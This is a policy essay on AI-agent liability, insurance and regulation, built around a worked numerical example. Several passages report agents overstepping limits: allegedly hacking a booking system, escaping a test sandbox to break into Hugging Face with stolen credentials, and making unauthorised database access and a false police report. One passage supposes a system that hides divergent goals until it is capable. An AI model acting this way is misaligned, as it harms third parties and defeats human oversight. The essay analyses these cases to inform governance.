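In theory, two companies that can bargain freely will assign each precaution to whichever can take it more cheaply, regardless of which one the law first holds liable. Herbosch doubts that this works well for AI, because experiments have not confirmed the theory and the parties know different things about an unpredictable product. The outcome also depends on bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate a promise from a developer to cover its losses, while a ten-person company accepts standard terms that may require it to cover the developer's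 losses.

The main argument for protecting small deployers is that they may have no realistic way to test what an agent will do. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an AI agent to get into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user could not realistically have tested for this beforehand. Lior told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Herbosch reaches a similar result by giving users more responsibility when they are better able to make an informed decision.

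That test is better than an exemption based on size. A company with ten employees can give an agent access to a thousand clients' databases, and companies that small are the least able to pay for the harm the agent causes. If small firms were exempt, larger ones could avoid liability by handing their riskiest agents to a small contractor. A small firm has a good case for protection if it followed the developer's instructions, but not if it switched off the safeguards.

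### Extra damages for warning cases

A firm with $200 million can pay only that much of the compensation for a $5 billion accident. Weil proposes collecting some of the money in advance through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would add them in smaller cases that the firm can afford to pay for, if those cases are signs of a danger too large to insure. The firm would then pay for the risk of a disaster even if the disaster never happened.

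Suppose the firm's agents cause a smaller accident, such as destroying one client's database and its backups, once in 10 years under C and once in 50 years under B. C then results in 0.08 more of these accidents a year than B. An extra award above $10.5 million per accident ($0.84 million divided by 0.08) would lead the firm to choose B.

To charge the firm for the whole risk, a court would need to set a larger award. Under either setting, there are 100 small cases for every disaster, and a disaster leaves $4.8 billion unpaid, so the award would have to be $48 million per small case. The firm would then expect to lose $2.5 million a year under C and earn $0.5 million under B, which matches the expected results for society. If the award were above $73 million, the firm would also give up B and go back to approving everything. An award of $12 million, a quarter of the right figure, would still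 get the firm to choose B, but an award of $96 million, double the right figure, would make it too cautious.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current American law doesn't fit this plan well. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and courts have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce it in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

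*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections, including that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a small case involved $2 million of harm, an award of nine times that would be $18 million, which is enough to move the firm to B but well short of $48 million. If the case involved only $500,000 of harm, the award would be $4.5 million, and the firm would stay at C.

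Warning cases may also be rare. If they were 20 times rarer, the award needed to change the firm's decision would be $210 million, more than the firm has. Weil concedes that the plan works badly where companies expect few warnings. Some AI failures could give little warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that reveals in a minor way that its goals differ from its users', so its owners can reprogram it or shut it down. A more capable system with the same goals might behave well until it could do something much worse.

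Companies might also prevent the small cases that warn of a larger danger without reducing that danger. With awards of $48 million, the firm would earn $0.5 million a year under B, but $2.3 million under C if the small cases stopped. It would therefore pay up to $1.8 million a year for a tool that stopped them, even if the tool did nothing to prevent the $5 billion accident. A check that protects individual databases but not the system that connects them might have this effect.

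Weil accepts that this is a problem and proposes making the award depend on how closely the two risks are correlated. Courts would allow it only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing more small cases would also make a disaster less likely. This is the right condition in principle, but a jury would have to judge how a precaution would affect a kind of accident that has never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that the resulting signal would be too indirect and noisy to make companies much more careful, and that a government scheme that charges them according to their risk would be better.

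The proposal for an extra award is most convincing where small and large accidents have the same cause. If an agent destroys one client's data because its key gave it access to everything, it could have destroyed the data of a thousand clients with the same key, and keys that give less access would prevent both accidents. The case for the award is much weaker if the accidents are linked only by the involvement of AI.

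### The law in December 2026

American courts could adopt strict liability for some AI systems by treating them as abnormally dangerous, as they do blasting with explosives. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes the doctrine as covering uncommon activities that create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. An office's coding agent would be hard to fit into that description. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT nevertheless includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

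California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it isn't liable because the AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it was careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it. In the worked example, AB 316 makes victims somewhat more likely to win, but they still can't collect more than $200 million from the firm.

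The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if nobody proves negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Axios expects the directive to make compensation for faulty AI software easier to get.

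The directive excludes most of the loss in the worked example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data they use solely for work. A driver might therefore have a claim for lost family photos, but not for a morning lost at the rental counter. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, so it normally does not cover a deployer that only chooses a loose autonomy setting, unless the deployer has substantially modified the product.

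A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have reached deployers more directly. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Under its presumption of causality, as Herbosch describes it, a court would have assumed that the fault caused the harm once a victim had shown both. That would have helped the victims in the earlier example, who could prove that the firm should have used B but not that B would have saved them. They now depend on each country's ordinary rules.

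The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

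Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to make firms pay for the risk they create, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays when the user's instructions contributed to the harm. A policy that relies on liability needs clear answers to both questions, because firms can't take into account payments they can't predict. Even with clear answers, such a policy doesn't address firms that can't pay.

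Scholars disagree about how central liability should be. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem. Companies that expect to pay for the harm they risk have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. This advantage is real for a company with enough money to lose, such as a large developer, but weaker for the typical small deployer.

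### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and other software. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness to reach Hugging Face's servers.

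California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

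OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

OpenAI built the agents and decided what they could do, so the court doesn't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. AB 316 was written to exclude the defense that the AI acted alone. If other labs have had the same trouble, OpenAI can say that its precautions were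 normal for the industry, but Bonta can reply that the other labs' trouble made the attack easier to foresee.

In the suit, Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its risky practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties, but not to compensate Hugging Face. These remedies don't depend on the size of the accident, so they could also work against a firm that couldn't pay for a disaster.

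In the worked example, a court could take back the extra $0.84 million a year that the firm earned by using C. But the state won't catch every firm, so the penalty has to exceed that gain by enough to make up for the firms it misses. The state would also have to discover the firm's setting before the $5 billion accident happened, and at OpenAI the problem came to light only after a break-in at another company.

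The attack is close to the warning cases Weil has in mind, since the agents did limited damage but might have done much more elsewhere. Bonta similarly treats the danger to the public, and not just the harm to Hugging Face, as the nuisance. If the court agrees, American law will have a way to make a company pay for a risk before the worst happens, without new rules on punitive damages. The court had not ruled by early December 2026, and the complaint's factual claims remain allegations.

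In a second suit, filed in the same court in November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents in which agents allegedly acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want court orders, not damages. If they win, all five companies would have to change at once, so none would lose customers to the others by being more careful.

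We will learn more from these cases about large developers than about ordinary deployers. OpenAI can afford to pay, has lawyers to contest what reasonable care means, and attracts the attention of an attorney general. None of this is true of a small software company that lets its agents run unchecked, and its victims would probably have to find one another and a lawyer themselves.

### Whether liability holds back useful agents

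Herbosch warns that imposing liability too readily could delay or stop technology that would benefit everyone, because companies would pay for early accidents but couldn't charge for benefits that come later or go to other people.

The worked example shows when this worry is justified. A firm that paid for all the harm it caused would still earn $0.5 million a year from B, so it would keep using agents. It would give up only the step from B to C, which costs society more than it saves. Weil expects companies facing full liability to spend more on safety and deploy more slowly, and sees that caution as the purpose of the rule.

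This reply fails when outsiders would gain from the agents' work. The second batch of work described earlier would save the firm $0.6 million a year and outsiders $0.7 million, at an expected cost to third parties of $1 million. A firm that pays for all the harm will refuse it. A government could pay the firm a subsidy of a little over $0.4 million a year to accept, and the public would still benefit overall. The firm would keep its full incentive to prevent accidents, because the subsidy wouldn't depend on whether accidents happened.

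Herbosch suggests that society should sometimes bear part of the risk instead. That can work if the firm still pays for enough of the harm. The firm accepts the extra work if it pays for less than 60% of the harm, and it prefers B to C as long as it pays for more than 25%, so it makes the right choice in both cases if its share is between 25% and 60%. The firm with $200 million pays for only 4%, which is too little for it to prefer B to C.

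Courts can also deter useful work by making mistakes. A firm that took reasonable care may still face years of litigation, and a jury that has just seen the damage may wrongly find it careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that even negligence liability could make developers too cautious, and suggests that judges might dismiss weak claims early. For deployers, a legislature could go further and list the precautions that count as reasonable care for a given kind of work, such as narrow access keys, tested backups and an automated check. Firms would then know how to avoid liability, though the list would need frequent revision as agents changed.

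## How to use insurance to put a price on autonomy

A firm with $200 million can't pay for a $5 billion accident, even if a court orders it to, but it can pay a yearly insurance premium. If the law requires the firm to buy insurance before its agents may act alone, a much richer insurer takes on part of the loss and charges for it in advance. The firm then pays for the risk even in years without an accident, and the insurer can charge more if the firm gives its agents more autonomy.

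### What a premium does to the firm's choice

Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover for harm to third parties. A fair premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. The accident would use up all $2 billion, so the fair premium is $0.4 million a year under B, where the chance of an accident is 1 in 5,000, and $2 million under C, where it is 1 in 1,000. The policy doesn't cover all the harm, so victims would also take the firm's own $200 million.

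| Firm's net result, $ million a year | B | C | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.46 | 2.30 | C |
| $500 million of cover, priced by setting | 1.36 | 1.80 | C |
| $2 billion of cover, priced by setting | 1.06 | 0.30 | B |
| $2 billion of cover, $2 million under either setting | −0.54 | 0.30 | C |

With $500 million of cover, C is still more profitable. The firm switches to B only if the law requires more than $1.05 billion.

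A premium that ignores the setting leaves C $0.84 million ahead of B, as before. Insurance priced this way can even make the firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the accident cost $2 billion instead of $5 billion, the policy would cover all of it, the firm would keep its $200 million, and C's advantage would grow to $1 million.

The insurer therefore has to know which setting the firm really uses. A firm that bought its policy at B's price and ran C without telling the insurer would gain $0.84 million a year and add $1.6 million to the insurer's expected claims. The insurer thus has a reason to inspect, for example by reading the agents' logs. Car insurers already offer some drivers a possible discount for agreeing to be monitored. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who agreed became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average before they were monitored.

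Insurers can refuse to pay a customer who has broken the terms of a policy, but this threat doesn't deter a firm that an accident would bankrupt anyway, and refusing to pay would hurt only the victims. A compulsory policy should therefore make the insurer pay victims even if the firm broke the terms. The insurer then has to penalize violations before any accident, by adding a surcharge or cancelling the policy. A firm without a policy would have to stop letting its agents act alone.

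An insurer needs to know less to refuse cover than to price it. Even if it can't tell whether the yearly chance of an accident under C is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 300, it can still refuse to insure C.

The insurer also has to check that human approval works. If reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, the fair price for $2 billion of cover is about $1.8 million under B, but only $0.2 million under C with the automated check. In that case, a discount for human approval would reward the more dangerous choice. Test results, such as the share of planted commands that the firm's safeguards stop, are a better basis for the price.

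Other precautions can lower premiums too. Suppose narrower access keys and separate backups limit the worst accident to $500 million, and the law requires no more cover than that. Full cover under C then has a fair price of $0.5 million, and the firm earns $2 million a year. That is $0.94 million more than it earns under B with wide access, enough to pay for a lot of work on keys and backups.

Actual premiums are higher than fair ones because an insurer must pay staff and hold money back for bad years. According to Trout, cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy's maximum payout. At 0.05%, $2 billion of cover costs $1 million a year, and the firm still makes $0.46 million under B. At 0.1%, the cover costs $2 million, and a firm under B would do better to go back to approving everything, even though B is worth $0.5 million a year to society.

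### When insurance makes firms more careful

People with insurance tend to take less care, so lawmakers who require it need some reason to expect that it will make firms more careful. Trout's December 2025 article sets out two conditions for this. First, something must already be making firms too careless, such as limited assets or the hope of a bailout. Otherwise, the insurer has nothing to correct. Second, the insurer's efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard its policies create. Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect".

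Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing accidents it would have to pay for. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers usually do much less to prevent accidents among consumers and small businesses, because studying each customer costs a lot relative to the premium.

Insurers also try harder to price a risk accurately when a single claim could do them serious damage. An insurer of mobile phones can guess at a price and correct it as claims come in, but no insurer can afford to price $2 billion accidents that way.

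Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to prevent losses. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the next year. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in prevention. Under negligence law, however, a monopoly insurer also has a reason to keep the whole industry's standards low, because courts judge each firm partly by what the others do. Strict liability removes that reason, and Trout prefers it for this purpose.

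Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably benefit from a law requiring such insurance. The article discloses the connection and says the company did not fund the research.

### What cyber insurance failed to do

Insurers have had more than two decades to improve computer security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk, and that many AI risks will be harder to reduce.

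For most of that time, companies rarely had to report attacks unless personal data leaked, so insurers had little idea how often other attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. Claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Insurers judged each customer's security mainly by long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption without revealing that it had set it up badly. Insurers that inspected more closely risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. This is like charging B and C the same price in the worked example.

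Insurers didn't learn much from the attacks either. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept findings out of the record, in case someone used them in a lawsuit. This protected customers from liability but made it harder to find out which safeguards worked.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. That was partly because of policy exclusions, and Trout concedes that the figure is little evidence of whether each customer paid the right price.

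Even crude premiums can discourage firms from overusing a risky technology, because a firm that does more business pays more. In the worked example, however, a high enough single price can move the firm from C back to A, but no single price can get it to stop at B. To get the firm to B, the insurer needs either a price that depends on the setting or a condition that rules out C.

Insurers' conditions have had some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with spreading multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. An insurer of agents would do well to start with conditions that are easy to test, such as backups that the agent cannot reach.

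Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, another law professor, had already made a broader objection in 2022, that most of what looks like regulation by insurers only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. For example, Trout reports their view that a deductible, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, is an absence of insurance and so can't make customers more careful than they would be without a policy.

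This objection is strong for a firm that could pay for its own accidents, because insurance at best leaves its incentives unchanged. But without insurance, the firm with $200 million bears only 4% of the harm. A premium based on $2 billion of cover makes it pay for much more of the risk.

Ben-Shahar and Logue defend insurers by comparing them with government regulators. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they note that regulators generally have no better information and aren't paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Both sides want better data on AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff favour laws that make companies report them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also ask for compulsory disclosure of severe incidents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers.

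### What happened when Texas made oil companies buy cover

Texas provides better evidence on firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Small oil and gas companies there could abandon a leaking well, go bankrupt and leave the state to pay. A 2001 law required every operator to have a bond or similar guarantee, under which another company pays if the operator doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of this guarantee depended on the operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

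In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the rule's staggered start to study its effects. Each operator had to comply when its annual licence next came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose to go last. Boomhower compared exits just before and just after the rule began, and compared the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies whose renewals weren't yet due.

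The rule raised the share of operators leaving the industry in a year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Most of the extra exits were among small companies. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, departing companies abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

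The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits because it compares the whole state before and after the law passed. Boomhower checked the results against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts. The other Texas oil rules that changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to have caused the fall.

Part of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving, not from the others becoming more careful. That is still a gain if the oil they produced was worth less than the damage it caused. But price can also drive out careful small companies. According to the Texas House Research Organization's *HB 2020*, supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rule argued that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price. They wanted producers with good records to be able to pay an annual fee instead.

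Companies can also pass a risk to whoever has the least to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that American oil and gas wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* quotes a description of wells passing through three or four owners until they reach someone who never intends to plug them. A deployer could similarly hand its riskiest work to a small contractor, so an insurance requirement should apply to the work regardless of who does it.

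### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

American nuclear plants have had compulsory insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Electricity companies had been unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, and insurers had no record of accidents to use in pricing it. The law also limits operators' liability.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds about $15 billion. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

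After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, out of the $140 million then available. The scheme has never had to pay for a much larger American accident, so nobody knows how well the second layer would work.

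Nuclear insurers inspect each site and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the government's inspection reports. A 1981 study found that the premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 study of accidents and near misses showed that the insurers had been closer.

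This is encouraging for anyone who has to price rare accidents, but the cover isn't cheap. The average site pays $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the amount insured. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost the firm in the worked example $6 million a year, four times the $1.5 million it gains from B after its own losses.

Collecting contributions after an accident avoids most of this cost, because firms pay nothing until then. Suppose 100 deployers like the one in the example each promise up to $20 million towards the losses from an accident at any of them. Together they would provide up to $2 billion, and if all use B, each can expect to pay $0.4 million a year.

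On its own, however, the promise would barely affect a firm's choice of setting. A firm that moves from B to C adds only $16,000 a year to its own expected contributions, but almost $1.6 million to the combined contributions of the other 99 firms. Those firms therefore have good reason to pay for inspectors and to expel a firm that uses C. The nuclear operators' own inspection body depended on the same interest in one another's safety.

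### Who should have to buy insurance

Trout would require only the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from large numbers of agents acting together. The developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the firm that owns it, because a captive has no reason to be stricter than its owner.

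Insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million of such cover today. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so they all gain when it prevents accidents. It could also borrow engineers from them. If the developers didn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

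Trout warns against the alternative of requiring many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of insurance each for all kinds of harm. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small policies and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. In the worked example, $100 million would be far too little to change the firm's choice.

But a requirement limited to developers does not directly affect that firm. The mutual would have to charge each developer according to how its customers supervise their agents, and the developer would have to pass the difference on to those customers. The developer can do this only if it can see their settings.

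In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) are more open to covering deployers. They compare compulsory insurance for some uses of AI to mandatory car insurance, and suggest tying premiums to safety standards. Several of them work for a Japanese insurance group, which would gain customers if insurance were compulsory.

The same insurance requirement wouldn't suit every deployer. An agent that drafts a shop's newsletters doesn't need $2 billion of cover, while an agent that can change the live systems of a thousand businesses may need more. If insurance were required only where one failure could spread that widely, there would be few enough policies for insurers to inspect each firm. Small firms running such agents would still have to insure, and they are the least able to pay for the damage themselves.

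### The market in late 2026

Most business insurance policies predate agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention agents and whose premiums don't account for them. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous agents.

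Insurers have started to remove this cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which pay for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Insurers are also rewriting cyber policies, and some now explicitly include AI, though the wording is inconsistent.

An exclusion can make a firm more careful or just leave its victims unpaid, depending on how much the firm has to lose. Suppose a firm has $2 billion in assets and an old policy that would cover the whole $5 billion accident, with a premium that is the same for every setting. The firm uses C because an accident would cost it nothing. If the insurer then excludes agents, the firm's expected accident losses are $1.6 million a year higher under C than under B. C earns only $1 million more, so the firm switches to B. Victims would recover less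 after an accident, but accidents would be a fifth as likely.

The firm with $200 million would stay at C after losing the same policy. Its victims would face the same risk as before but recover $200 million instead of $5 billion.

American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the law requires separate cover for those. No law requires separate cover for the AI risks that insurers exclude. A few specialist companies are trying to fill the gap. Trout, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, as well as Trout's own employer.

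Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. A law that required every deployer to have $2 billion of cover now would therefore amount to a ban on autonomy for many of them. Raising the requirement in steps as cover becomes available would be more sensible.

Better insurance might also help firms that trust agents too little. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. In another, over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. Insurers helped write the report that gives these figures and stand to gain from such answers, and the worry about errors may be justified. But a small firm may reasonably avoid an agent that carries even a tiny chance of ruining it. If the firm can afford a predictable yearly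 premium, insurance would let it use an agent that is safe enough for everyone else.

### How to price an agent from records of its actions

An insurer can't set one price for a model, because the same model may be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, published in June 2026, proposes pricing each job from the record of what the agent did, the customer it worked for, and the property it could have damaged.

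Software sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then rates each action on how hard it would be to undo, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the job it comes, and how clearly any loss could be traced to the agent. The first rating multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. The score for the whole job combines its average action with its riskiest ones, and a simple formula turns that score into a chance of a claim.

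The expected claim is

*p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × *M*.

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer has agreed to bear. *M* is the average loss after subtracting the deductible, up to the policy's limit. Suppose a job has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and the policy has a $20,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. *M* is then $50,000. If *v* is 0.8 and *ρ* is 10%, the expected claim is $360. The insurer adds a margin for its costs and another for the worst 5% of outcomes.

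The insurer can use the same estimate to decide when to require human approval. If a review costs $20, the insurer should require it only for actions where it would prevent more than $20 in expected claims. This is more precise than requiring approval for every deletion, since most deletions do no harm.

In 25,000 simulated jobs, the method's average pricing error was $569 a job, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. That single price overcharged customers with little at risk by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, reviews chosen by the method reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

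These results are less impressive than they look. No insurer yet has a long history of claims for agents, so the losses came from rules that use the same information as the prices, and the prices were bound to fit them well. Experts accepted 295 of 300 assigned losses, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but not that real claims would match them. In a harder test, the risk score had to pick out coding jobs that went wrong. Given one failed job and one successful one, it would rank the failed job as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

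The method also requires agents to have a fixed role and limited permissions. An insurer can compare thousands of jobs in which an agent updates customer records, but the jobs done by an agent that may do anything have too little in common to compare. A firm that wants a lower premium would therefore have a reason to narrow what its agents can do.

Records of ordinary jobs reveal little about an accident that happens once in 1,000 years. But they can show which setting a firm actually uses and how often a safeguard stops something dangerous, which is enough to separate B from C. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest also testing the agent itself, much as cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a customer's systems. They also want model developers to help insurers monitor customers' safeguards, because monitoring would be harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

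### When one model fails everywhere at once

Insurance works best when accidents happen to different customers at different times. Suppose 1,000 firms all use B, each has $2 billion of cover, and the insurer can expect one accident among them every five years. At a fair price, the firms together pay $400 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is only about 1 in 870, so an insurer with $4 billion in reserve, enough to pay for two accidents, is fairly safe.

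But agents at different firms often depend on the same model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose half of each firm's risk comes from a hidden flaw in a shared model, and that flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing accidents at 100 of the firms at once. Each firm is as risky as before, so the fair premium hasn't changed. But the insurer could now owe $200 billion, equal to 500 years of premiums.

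Signing up more customers does not solve this. If *q* is the yearly chance of a shared failure, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that the variance of the average claim per firm approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

as the number of firms grows. *S* is the average claim per firm in a year with a shared failure, and *I* is the average in other years. In this example *q* is 0.001, *S* is $200 million and *I* is $0.2 million. The square root of the variance, a measure of how far a year's claims typically stray from the average, is $6.3 million per firm, about 16 times the fair premium.

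An insurer with many customers has a reason to care about this overlap that no single deployer has. A firm pays the same for its own accident whether or not 99 others have one that day, but an insurer that covers all 100 has to pay every claim at once. The insurer could offer a discount to firms whose automated check uses a model from a different developer than the agent's, since that model is less likely to share the agent's flaws.

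Insurers can also protect themselves by excluding shared failures from their policies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend this for losses that begin with the model provider, as long as nobody can insure them. The exclusion would keep insurers solvent, but the deployer would stop paying for a large part of the risk, and victims of a shared failure could not rely on the policy.

Waiting for a disaster to reveal the problem could be worse. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American business policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks and quickly withdrew cover or raised its price. Trout reports that at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. If insurers stopped covering AI in the same way, firms that had done nothing wrong might have to switch off agents their customers depended on.

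A government could agree in advance to pay for shared failures above some amount, as the United States now does for terrorism. Trout warns that such a promise creates severe moral hazard if it is badly designed, so the government should charge for it. In the example, the shared failure accounts for half of each firm's fair premium, so the charge should be $0.2 million a year under B and $1 million under C. If a firm paid the same for either setting, it would again have less reason to choose B.

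## When to require safeguards by regulation

Liability and insurance charge a firm for the risk it creates and let it choose how much autonomy to give its agents. A regulator can instead require a particular safeguard and penalise any firm that lacks it, without waiting for an accident. Such a requirement suits a firm that couldn't pay for a disaster, because the penalty can be small enough for it to pay. But the regulator has to know which safeguard to require and check that it works.

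### Four questions about the risk

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it could escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

A deployer usually knows best what its agents can access and how much time they save. A regulator with reports from a thousand firms may know more about how often a popular model deletes the wrong thing. Nobody knows much about accidents that happen once in 1,000 years. Comparing what deployers and regulators know therefore doesn't clearly favour either liability or regulation.

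The next two favour regulation, at least for the firm in the worked example. It could pay only 4% of the damage from a $5 billion accident. It might also escape many of the claims, because several companies would have contributed to the accident and the losses would be spread across many people. If ten million people lost $500 each, few would find it worth suing alone.

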